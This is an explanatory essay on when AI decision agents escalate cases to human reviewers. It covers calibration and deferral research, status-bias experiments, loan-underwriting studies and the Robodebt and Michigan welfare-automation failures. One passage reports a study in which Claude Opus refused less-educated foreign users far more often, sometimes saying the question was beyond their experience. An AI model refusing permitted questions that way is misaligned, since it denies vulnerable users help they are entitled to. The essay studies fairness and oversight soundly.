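Real models make this kind of mistake, as Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, showed for older image and text classifiers. They used five datasets in which a misleading cue usually goes along with the right answer:

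- photos of celebrities, where the task is hair colour and the cue is gender
- online comments (toxicity, with mentions of Christianity as the cue)
- photos of birds (waterbird or landbird, with the background as the cue)
- chest X-rays (fluid around the lung, with a support device such as a chest tube as the cue)
- pairs of sentences (whether one implies the other, with negation words as the cue)

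They divided each dataset into groups by answer and cue, then tracked each group's accuracy as the model abstained more. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. The accuracy of the group that started lowest fell on the celebrity photos and went up and down on the birds, X-rays and comments. On the sentence pairs, that group's accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent once the model abstained on half the cases, while the next-worst group's rose from 77 to 95 percent.

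Jones and colleagues also spread the same numbers of right and wrong predictions at random across the groups, much like the evenly spread review in the earlier examples. The worst group did better under this random arrangement than under the real one. In the real arrangement, that group had unusually many confident errors, which abstention removes last. In the X-ray data, the worrying group is patients who have fluid around the lung but no chest tube, and who may therefore be undiagnosed and untreated.

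The experiment is evidence for the mechanism but not for harm to low-status people in particular, because these groups are not rich and poor people. It also points to a remedy, since abstaining improved accuracy for every group when Jones and colleagues trained models to be similarly accurate across groups before any abstention. That training requires knowing who belongs to which group, and deployers often don't know this.

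### Learning to defer

A confidence cut-off ignores whether the person would do any better. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed, trains the model to take that into account. For each case, training penalises the system by

(1 − *s*) × *M* + *s* × *D*

where *s* is 1 if the case goes to a person and 0 if the model decides, *M* is the model's loss on the case and *D* is the person's. The older method replaces *D* with a fixed charge for every escalation. Madras and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent if the person is equally good at every case. In their example, a model is poor at spotting one type of melanoma but the doctor is even worse, so the model should decide despite its doubts.

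Tests of the method used the records of criminal defendants and of patients, with small neural networks as both the models and the simulated decision-makers. One test made the simulated decision-maker unreliable about younger defendants by flipping its decisions on them 30 percent of the time. The model then sent it fewer cases involving young defendants and more involving older ones. The best combinations of model and decision-maker were more accurate than either alone, and the most accurate of these also did best on the subgroup where accuracy was lowest.

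This is good for accuracy but troubling for access to a person. If an agency's staff handle poor claimants' cases badly, an agent trained this way will learn to keep those cases away from staff. The claimants may get fewer wrong decisions, but they lose their human reviewer, and the agency has less reason to train its staff.

### Can language models tell when they are wrong?

Developers of language-model agents often skip this training and simply ask the model whether to act or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this with eight models, telling them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. One model, GPT-5-mini, became more likely to act than escalate once accuracy passed about 53 percent. Two others had estimated switching points above 100 percent, so they tended to escalate even when the prediction was almost certainly right. Size and model family did not predict the switching point.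 A deployer that replaces one model with another could therefore change whose cases reach a person, even if the rule stays the same.

Without that information, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 percent of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Averages hid much of the problem. GPT-5-mini estimated its average accuracy at 80 percent, close to the true 78, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one type of loan application and overestimated it by 27 points on one type of online comment. Telling it the relative severity of a mistake and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 65 to 87 percent. But the prompts in that test also stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be, which is the information a deployer is least likely to have about an unusual group. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* likewise concludes that better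 calibration helps more than a better decision rule.

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, tested whether models' confidence stays reliable across different kinds of people. They gave nine language models 2,364 medical exam questions, with and without a sentence about the patient's sexual orientation or religion. When the sentence described the patient as homosexual, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 3 points, or about 72 more wrong answers, while its average confidence fell by only 0.1 points. Its accuracy fell by 1.4 points when the patient was described as heterosexual. A confidence cut-off would probably let through most of the extra errors about homosexual patients. Other models' confidence fell along with their accuracy. OpenBioLLM-70B's accuracy fell by 7.2 points and its confidence by 5.5, though its calibration still got worse. This evidence is only indirectly relevant to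 low-status people, because sexual orientation isn't rank or wealth.

A much smaller test, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), asked six models to identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, confidence either had no relation to accuracy or was higher when they were wrong.

Other results are more reassuring. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) predicted that a model called Jev would be unusually badly calibrated on Indian English. Its calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.063 on that task, compared with a median of 0.157 on seven others. *Zuse* (2026) reports that the miscalibration of a model for European languages varied by task but hardly at all by language. Both tests concern classifying text, not deciding people's claims, but they give some reason not to assume that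 a model's confidence is always unreliable for the people least represented in its training data.

### Escalation by apparent importance

An agent that escalates important cases has to estimate how serious or complicated each case is from the message and any records it can read. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common design in which a small classifier sends easy requests to a quick answer and hard ones to long reasoning. In the paper's illustration, a quick answer costs $0.0015 and a long one $0.19, so a case that looks simple can get less computation as well as less human attention. One of the paper's examples puts simple business-loan applications on a fast track, although a loan officer still makes every final decision.

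The wording of a request can affect these estimates. *TickIt* (2025) describes a language-model system that decides which support tickets from cloud-computing customers to escalate. Its performance varied with how individual customers expressed themselves, and it wrongly escalated some tickets that didn't name the product the customer was using. In medicine, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models' treatment recommendations changed more than clinicians' did in response to a patient's gender and style of language. Wang and colleagues report that one trigger for bringing in a worker at Alibaba was an algorithm that detected frustration or scepticism in the chat. Customers who stay polite or give up quietly presumably trigger it less often.

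No published study appears to measure whether a deployed agent escalates cases differently according to a person's rank. Wang and colleagues break their results down by the reason for escalation, not by who the customer was. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), about an agent for customers of a regulated business, reports that more than 90 percent of the cases that needed a person reached one. An overall figure like this can't show whether escalation differs by rank. If 5 percent of distressed customers wrote in a way the agent misread, it could miss all of them and still send the other 95 percent to a person.

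### Experiments with status cues

Researchers have instead run laboratory experiments that keep the request the same and change a detail about the person. Some measure the quality of the answer. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies in front of 1,817 multiple-choice questions for three models that are now old. On the 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three were less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers of English. Claude Opus refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent without a biography. In some refusals, it said the question was outside the user's experience, although it answered the same question correctly for others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies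 were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect.

*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) varied only the user's name, using Chilean first and last names. Three models' answers differed systematically by name in vocabulary, stance and content, most consistently for requests about employment. Such names suggest ethnicity and gender as well as class, so status alone may not explain the differences.

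Names seem to affect models' decisions less than the wording of their answers. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) also used Chilean surnames, with eight models and 8,256 responses. When forced to guess, most of the models strongly associated elite surnames with prestigious schools and universities. But when they scored otherwise identical candidates for jobs, fellowships, university places or legal aid, the surname made almost no difference. The largest apparent advantage for elite names was about 0.1 standard deviations, in Llama 4 Maverick. Each profile contained explicit evidence on four criteria, which may have left little for a surname to influence. A surname could have more influence on how a model judges a vague complaint to a shop.

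Scarcity may also affect whom an agent favours. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) had five models play a professor answering emails from people who wanted an article, a dataset or a CV. Every model approved every request when requests came one at a time, but the models showed strong preferences when they could help only one person. GPT-4o chose a PhD candidate over an undergraduate, a postdoctoral researcher and a tenured professor in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions. Three large models favoured applicants from the Global South, mainly those from poor countries, while two small models favoured the Global North. An agent that ranks cases for a few reviewers must make a similar choice, so testing it on one case at a time could miss a preference that affects the queue.

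The experiment most similar to an agent deciding when to escalate found that models escalated poorer patients more often. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same account of a two-week headache with blurred vision. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent 23 percent of patients to the emergency room when they mentioned living in a nice postcode and 73 percent when they mentioned public housing, although it rated the symptoms as equally severe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 63 percent of privately insured patients and all uninsured ones. GPT-5.4-mini's rates ranged only from 87 to 100 percent. Only Gemini's rate changed with ZIP code alone, by 11.4 points, and none of its 2,100 explanations in that part of the test mentioned income or location. Wong thinks the models may treat poor patients as unable to get a follow-up appointment. Since these symptoms need urgent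 attention in any patient, the richer patients got worse advice. But the test used only one set of symptoms, and an unnecessary emergency visit would cost a poor patient the most.

A larger study suggests that which patients get more depends on the type of care the model is recommending. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models sent homeless patients to urgent care more often and recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients.

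Rank can also affect confidence, which connects the two routes. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) told models that a person of a given level of expertise had endorsed an answer to a maths, legal or medical question. Wrong endorsements reduced accuracy by about 2 points when the endorser had the least expertise and 36 points when the endorser had the most, and the models became more confident in the errors that high-ranking endorsers caused. If the same happens when a manager and a shift worker disagree about hours, the agent may side with the manager and be too confident to escalate. This extrapolates from expertise to seniority in a warehouse, which is a weaker reason for trust.

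### When confidence protects marginal cases

Despite these problems, an uncertainty rule can serve low-status people better than a money threshold. Suppose the 100 irregular claims in the earlier example are all for small sums. A money threshold would leave all 30 errors uncorrected. A calibrated agent with the same 200 reviews would leave 14, or 6 if there were enough reviewers for all 300 uncertain claims. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that models tend to be more uncertain about people in under-represented groups, so an agent that reports its uncertainty honestly should send more of their cases to a person. Borrowers with thin credit files could benefit, because their scores are noisy.

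Designers can also set a separate cut-off for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) does this to keep every group's error rate within a chosen limit, so the model answers less often for groups where it makes more mistakes. The tests used exam questions, not people's cases. A single cut-off can also produce fairly similar abstention rates across groups. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models of schoolchildren's learning abstained at similar rates across genders (19 to 22 percent of cases), though they abstained more for older pupils (22 to 29 percent) than for younger ones (15 to 18 percent).

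Escalating more cases to a person doesn't always help the claimants. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises confidence-based abstention for falling disproportionately on small subgroups. A claimant whose case is escalated may wait weeks while others get an answer in seconds, and for someone who needs the money now, the wait could be worse than a modest risk of error.

Calibrating an agent for a group also requires checked examples from that group, so an uncertainty rule needs random checks just as a money threshold does. In the benefits example, a review of 50 randomly chosen irregular claims would find about 12 errors, compared with the two or three that the agent's 95 percent confidence implies.

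## Does human review make decisions more accurate?

The examples so far assumed that reviewers catch most of the agent's mistakes and never spoil a correct decision. Real reviewers also overturn decisions that were right. Let *p* again be the probability that the agent is wrong and *r* the catch rate, and let *w* be the probability that a reviewer overturns a correct decision. Review reduces the number of errors only if

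*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *w*

In the marketplace example, the agent gets 5 percent of disputes wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of its errors, so review reduces errors only if *w* stays below 4.2 percent. If reviewers wrongly overturned 5 percent of correct decisions, reviewing all 10,000 disputes would correct 400 errors and create 475 new ones. Customers would then do better in the unreviewed tier. A more accurate agent is harder to improve on. If it got only 1 percent of disputes wrong and reviewers still caught 80 percent of its errors, *w* would have to stay below 0.8 percent.

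The effect of review also depends on which decisions the deployer sends to reviewers. If reviewers see only refusals and can only uphold or reverse them, their mistakes may delay a customer's money but can't take away a refund that the agent granted. The deployer pays for wrong reversals. *Unequal Uncertainty* describes the opposite case in lending, where a model rates an applicant as low-risk but marks the prediction as uncertain, and an employee then refuses the loan, perhaps out of prejudice or a dislike of uncertain predictions.

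### Car loans before and after a shock

Lending provides some of the best evidence on the accuracy of human and machine judgement, because lenders eventually learn who repaid. This evidence is about statistical scoring systems, not language-model agents.

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, analysed a randomised experiment at one of the ten largest US car lenders, which introduced automated underwriting (deciding whether to lend and on what terms) in 2013. The lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications to either the machine or its human underwriters, and about 140,000 became loans. The machine's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and were 6.8 percent less likely to default. According to the published abstract, people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on riskier and more complex ones. The machine's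 advantage in profit was 4.1 percentage points for the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores and 1.9 points for the quarter with the highest, which is evidence against the view that marginal cases most need a person.

The underwriters did worse than the machine partly because of their incentives. The lender charged more and required an exception when a loan to a high-risk borrower exceeded 125 percent of the car's value. Underwriters had to compete with other lenders for each loan, and they took on unusually risky borrowers just below that threshold. After three years, the machine's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. An employer could reduce this problem by rewarding its staff differently.

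The experiment also measures success from the lender's side. The machine charged 0.44 percentage points more interest, which raises profit and costs the borrower money. Fewer defaults are good for borrowers too, but nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the results don't show whether people or the machine wrongly refused more applicants. (Some evidence suggests that automation improved Black-owned firms' access to loans, which the section on lending covers.)

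The economy was stable during that experiment. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) compared automated and human underwriting before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, using 179,968 car loans from the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen. At certain credit scores (720 at Nissan, 660 and 700 at Volkswagen), the share of loans that the lender underwrote automatically jumped by 16 to 24 percentage points. Borrowers just above and below a cut-off are otherwise similar, so a gap in their default rates probably comes from the underwriting method.

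Khoei found no significant gap in loans from before the pandemic, which is consistent with the earlier experiment because these borrowers had fairly good credit scores. Automated underwriting clearly got worse for loans made after the pandemic began, both near the cut-offs and in a broader comparison of fully automated lenders with lenders that also used people.

| Time since the loan began | Extra defaults on automated loans near the cut-offs | Extra defaults at fully automated lenders |
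|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 24 months | 9.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 36 months | 14.3 points | 2.6 points |

The estimates near the cut-offs are surprisingly large, given that only 2.7 percent of loans in that sample defaulted within 36 months. Crossing a cut-off changed the method for only about one loan in twelve, so these estimates come from scaling up a much smaller raw gap. The comparison between lenders is cruder, but the size of its estimates is more believable.

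Human underwriters responded to the pandemic by making smaller loans over shorter periods. Khoei argues that they expected layoffs in the worst-hit industries and saw that government support had inflated credit scores, whereas the models still relied on older data. The gap narrowed later, probably because lenders updated their models. At fully automated lenders, the rise in defaults was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value, and interest rates rose most for the same groups. So poorer borrowers fared worse without human underwriters when conditions changed. But the human underwriters protected their employer partly by lending less, and some people who got a smaller loan could presumably have repaid a larger one.

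Lenders with human underwriters moved only 2.6 percent of their loans from automated to human underwriting after the shock. Their staff had little spare capacity, and training new underwriters takes a long time. A deployer that dismisses its reviewers in years without a shock, when the machine does as well as they do, may therefore be unable to replace them once the machine starts to fail.

### Loan officers who see the machine's advice

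In both studies, people and machines mostly worked separately, but under a stakes-tiered rule the reviewer usually sees what the agent proposes to do. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines a closer arrangement at a Chinese small-business lender. A machine-learning model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the decision.

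The 18,490 loans in the sample earned an average of 13,153 yuan each, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the model's recommendations. By this estimate, the officers raised average profit but reduced it on about 43 percent of the loans. The comparison probably overstates their contribution, because it assumes that the same borrowers would have defaulted at the same rate under the model's terms. Under that assumption, lending more to somebody who repays raises profit almost automatically.

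More important for borrowers, about 61 percent of the loans went to people the model had recommended refusing. They got loans because officers could overrule the model. Officers also charged lower interest than the model recommended, averaging 14.5 percent instead of 18.2. The company doesn't keep records of applicants it rejected, but it told Chen and colleagues that officers rarely refused someone the model had approved.

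The officers added more profit when their notes contained information that the model lacked, such as a son's willingness to help with repayments or the reason for a lawsuit. They added less, or reduced profit, in these circumstances:

- the borrower came from the officer's home town
- the officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues
- the decision fell in the busiest hours or close to a holiday
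- the officer asked for documents that the model had already processed

These effects were modest, and lower profit for the lender isn't always bad for the borrower. An officer who gives someone from home a cheap loan costs the company money and saves the borrower the same amount.

Chen and colleagues attribute the last item to algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice even when it outperforms the people available. They give the same explanation for the largest effect, a drop of about 1.5 percentage points in the officers' contribution when the borrower also had loans elsewhere. That seems a little harsh on the officers, since those cases may be harder for a person to judge.

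In July 2024, the company began to give the default rate of an officer's loans the same weight as the number approved. Information about family support and business prospects then contributed more to profit, and the effect of home-town ties faded. But the costs of fatigue and algorithm aversion grew. Better incentives evidently made officers try harder, which helped when they had useful information but hurt when they were tired or overconfident.

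### Policies that assume people can check

Governments often require human review without evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people.

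An agency can get around a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the system produces. A later section describes such token reviews in the dismissal of drivers. Some of these laws also let people request a review afterwards, which helps only those who know about it and can wait.

Discretion helps only if officials use it well. Green gives the example of American judges who often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

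"Meaningful" review usually means that the reviewer can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information. Green doubts that reviewers can meet the last two conditions. In experiments, explanations have made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. Training reduces but doesn't eliminate automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and scrutinise the case less. A reviewer with this bias may miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. Police in London judged matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were.

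Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to identify the bad predictions, which helps explain the findings above. Green thinks this oversight also does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe and shifts the blame to front-line workers. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although the department's leaders had chosen to use the system. Green would require agencies to show that their proposed oversight works, and to get public approval, before they use an algorithm.

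If he is right, people in the unreviewed tier lose little by missing a review, and their complaint should be about the agent itself. But his conclusion may be too pessimistic for the cases that tiered rules cover. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did realistic versions of their own work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise criticises research on overseeing AI, including agents, for relying on artificial tasks. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that some judges outperform algorithms. In one experiment it describes, people who saw an algorithm's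 advice predicted better than people who didn't, though still worse than the algorithm alone.

Reviewers are also likely to be more useful for catching misread documents and misapplied rules than for correcting predictions of risk. Much of Green's evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and a reviewer has nothing to check a forecast against. But someone reviewing a benefit claim can compare the agent's figure with the payslip. When staff in Michigan re-examined automated findings of unemployment fraud, they reversed most of them, as the next section describes.

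### Discriminatory recommendations

Reviewers have particular trouble with discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some had no AI support. Others had a small statistical model, either a "fair" one that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

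Participants followed the generic and fair models equally often. Even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and say they found no automation bias. Yet participants favoured women when they had no AI advice, and discriminated against women and Italians when they used the generic model. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans. A biased model can therefore affect many applicants even when reviewers resist most of its advice.

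*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that people followed AI advice much more closely. The study asked 528 people in the United States to pick three of five candidates for jobs such as housekeeper or computer systems analyst. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other racial group. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose both groups at similar rates. When simulated AI advice moderately favoured one group, participants favoured it to almost exactly the same degree. When the advice recommended only one group, they favoured that group about 90 percent of the time for high-status jobs and about 85 percent for low-status ones. The pay and status of the job therefore made little difference to how much human reviewers protected applicants.

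The participants were not professional recruiters, and Wilson and colleagues gave them only four minutes for each set of résumés to mimic the time pressure of real screening. Because the candidates were equally good, no single recommendation was clearly wrong, and participants lost nothing by following the advice. The bias was visible only across many recommendations, so a reviewer who decides a few cases may never notice it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises a related difficulty with the EU's AI law, under which overseers are supposed to protect people from unfair decisions without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. Comparing outcomes across groups is a better way to find this kind of error than asking each reviewer to review more carefully.

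### What makes a review worth having

To be useful, a reviewer needs enough time to examine the case and evidence beyond the agent's output. The Chinese loan officers had a half-hour interview and could ask about a lawsuit or a struggling business. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary of a refund request knows less than the agent did. By phoning the customer or opening the original document, the reviewer could discover that the agent misunderstood the request.

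The reviewer also needs authority to overrule the agent in practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career, and that reviewers should have to justify agreement as well as disagreement. If only disagreement requires an explanation, a busy employee will find it easier to agree. Authority won't help the affected person much if the reviewer sees the job as protecting the employer. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers clear guidance on when to override and showing them data on their own performance and possible biases.

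Finally, reviewers should form their own view before they see the recommendation. Green, despite his scepticism, cites experiments in which this improved decisions. Credit analysts in the US car-loan market do something similar. They evaluate each application independently, without seeing all the factors behind the automated system's recommendation. By contrast, the approval screen Amazon recommends for AI agents shows the agent's reasoning along with the request.

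All this makes review more expensive. With $8 reviews that catch 80 percent of errors, the marketplace's threshold was $200. A glance that costs $1 and catches 10 percent of errors would give the same threshold, so we can't judge the quality of reviews from the threshold alone. If a proper review took 30 minutes instead of 15, cost $16 and caught 95 percent of errors, the threshold would rise to about $337. Customers with $300 disputes would then lose human review, unless the marketplace kept a shorter review for them.

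## What happened when welfare agencies automated cases that staff had no time for?

Welfare agencies have long had far more questionable records than staff to check them. In the 2010s, agencies in Australia and the US state of Michigan used software to process cases that staff had previously ignored or decided by hand. Hundreds of thousands of people received demands for money or accusations of fraud that had no sound basis. The software followed fixed rules and lacked the flexibility of a language-model agent. A royal commission called the Australian system "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

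### Robodebt and the leftover cases

Australian unemployment benefit and similar payments depend on what the recipient earned each fortnight. To find overpayments, the Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Staff had time to investigate only about 20,000 mismatches a year, according to *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues at the office of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies.

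The royal commission's overview, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), confirms that officers reviewed those 20,000 because their files had the strongest likelihood of overpayment and the largest discrepancies. The department left everyone else alone. This was a sensible use of scarce staff, and it resembles the money threshold in the earlier examples.

In late 2014, officials proposed automating the cases that staff had no time for. In an early draft, which appears in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), they promised to deal with "a pool of residual work which currently exceeds our capacity". The pool contained 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which staff would have needed 43 years to work through at their usual pace. By September 2016, the new online system, which the press called Robodebt, was sending about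 20,000 letters a week, and the department expected to make 783,000 assessments in 2016–17.

Officials expected to save more than a billion dollars because they assumed that hundreds of thousands of unexamined mismatches meant as many uncollected debts. The royal commission pointed out that a mismatch isn't necessarily an overpayment, and that the officers had probably already found most of the overpaid money. The second point applies to any rule that gives people the most suspicious cases. A smaller share of the leftover cases are real debts, so software that treats them all as debts will be wrong more often than it would be on the cases the staff took.

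Robodebt also had a different baseline from the examples in earlier sections, where every case ended in a decision whether or not a person reviewed it. Before Robodebt, a small mismatch led to no decision at all, because pursuing a small debt by hand could cost more than the debt was worth. Automated letters cost very little, so people with small mismatches lost that protection. Automation therefore created adverse decisions, and with them errors, where there had been none, rather than moving errors from large cases to small ones.

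### How averaging turned a correct payment into a debt

The tax office's figure was usually a total for the year or for the period the employer specified, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. If the recipient didn't supply fortnightly figures, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period.

Suppose a shop worker earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the financial year, then loses her job. For the remaining 13 fortnights, she truthfully declares no earnings and receives $600 a fortnight in benefits. Under the rules, simplified here, she can earn $100 a fortnight before her benefit falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar. Her employer reports paying her $13,000 for the year, and the system spreads this over all 26 fortnights.

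| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $600 | $400 |
| Apparent overpayment each fortnight | $0 | $200 |
| Apparent debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $2,600 |
| Debt with 10 percent penalty | $0 | $2,860 |

She owes nothing, but the system calculates a debt of $2,860. If her employer had given the dates of the job, the system would have averaged her pay over the correct half of the year and found no debt. But employers only had to give the financial year.

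Averaging can also make a debt too small, but the department's analysis of the 866,857 records found that it increased debts by 13 percent overall, the National Anti-Corruption Commission reports. In November 2014, policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the method did not comply with the law and that they couldn't see how anyone would defend the resulting decisions in court. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 didn't mention averaging. The commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

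### Who had to find the payslips

Under the manual process, an officer who suspected an overpayment asked the recipient for payslips. If that failed, the officer generally used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, then typed the fortnightly figures into a calculator. Guidelines allowed averaging only after the officer had tried every other way of finding the actual income.

Robodebt left nearly all of this work to recipients. Meers and colleagues note that people had to enter earnings from up to six financial years earlier, although nobody had warned them to keep the records. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or refused to help. Officials had left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online.

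Many people never replied, and in pilots in 2015 only about 40 percent of recipients got in touch. The department wrote to the addresses it had on file, but former recipients had often moved. Others logged in and confirmed the annual total, which was correct, without being warned that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76 percent of those who had been through the online process, had debts based on averaging, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*.

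Meers and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the system would calculate an accurate debt only if the recipient was "ready, willing and able" to enter the right information. The risk of a wrong debt was therefore highest for people who had moved, had irregular work or struggled with online forms. The paper also called the debts accurate on the information available to the department, a judgment that now looks much too generous. The Ombudsman had incomplete information because a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission later found.

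### The toll

Robodebt raised 794,000 legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people, according to Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, and the government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion. That averages about $2,200 per debt, which was trivial to a department that expected to save over a billion dollars but equals nearly three fortnights of unemployment benefit at 2025 rates. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government had wrongly collected more than $750 million from 381,000 people. It could take the money from a person's current benefit or tax refund, and it also used debt collectors. Some people first heard of their supposed debt from these collectors. Within months of the full launch, newspapers reported debt notices at Christmas and the suicide of a young man.

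The Federal Court ruled against the scheme in 2019. A settlement in 2020 was worth $1.2 billion, and another in 2025 cost $548.5 million.

"Unfounded" here means that the department legally had no valid evidence for these debts, but some of the people had probably been overpaid. We therefore can't treat 794,000 as a count of people who owed nothing, or use it to calculate the error rate of the unreviewed cases. Michigan's records are better for that because the state went back and checked.

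### Michigan's two groups of fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud and set penalties. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency hoped to replace more than 400 workers, about a third of its staff. Like Robodebt, MiDAS used fixed rules. Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that MiDAS treated small discrepancies in a claimant's records as possible fraud and gave the claimant ten days to respond. The penalty was four times the amount in dispute, on top of repayment.

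The agency stopped making decisions by computer alone in August 2015 and later re-examined its findings. Reported error rates differ, mainly because they cover different groups and dates.

| Fraud findings | Number reviewed | Share wrong or reversed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first reviews | about 22,000 | 93% | Route Fifty |
| Computer alone, later total | 40,195 | 85% | Charette |
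| Some staff involvement, 2017 reviews up to May | 14,454 | 47.5% | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency |
| Some staff involvement, later total | 22,589 | 44% | Charette |

The 93 percent comes from the first batch of computer-only cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* describes as only some of the findings. If that batch is part of the later total, about three-quarters of the remaining computer-only findings must also have been wrong. The 47.5 percent comes from a progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and is close to the final 44 percent. In May 2017, the agency counted roughly 28,000 cases with staff involvement, more than the later figure, so it may have reclassified some.

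By any of these counts, findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often. If the comparison were perfectly fair, this would mean that staff prevented far more than half the errors. Suppose chance alone had decided which suspicious cases went to staff. Out of every 100, the claimant would have been innocent in 85 and guilty in 15. For only 44 percent of the staff's fraud findings to be wrong, they must have dropped about 73 of the 85 false accusations, or 86 percent, while keeping all 15 true ones. That would be a very strong argument for human review.

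But cases were not assigned to staff at random, so the same gap could appear even if staff review caught no errors. In an invented example, findings are wrong 40 percent of the time when the file contains a reply from the claimant or employer and 90 percent of the time when it doesn't, whoever decides. If nine in ten of the staff's cases have a reply but only one in ten of the computer's do, then 45 percent of the staff's findings and 85 percent of the computer's will be wrong. These numbers nearly reproduce Michigan's results, even though staff catch no errors in the example. If staff instead got the most confusing files, the comparison could understate the benefit of their review. To measure the effect of review, the agency would have needed to send a random sample of cases to staff and count the ones they dropped as well as the ones they upheld.

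A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was innocent, either. In some cases, the agency reversed its finding unless the employer supplied weekly wage records, and employers often didn't.

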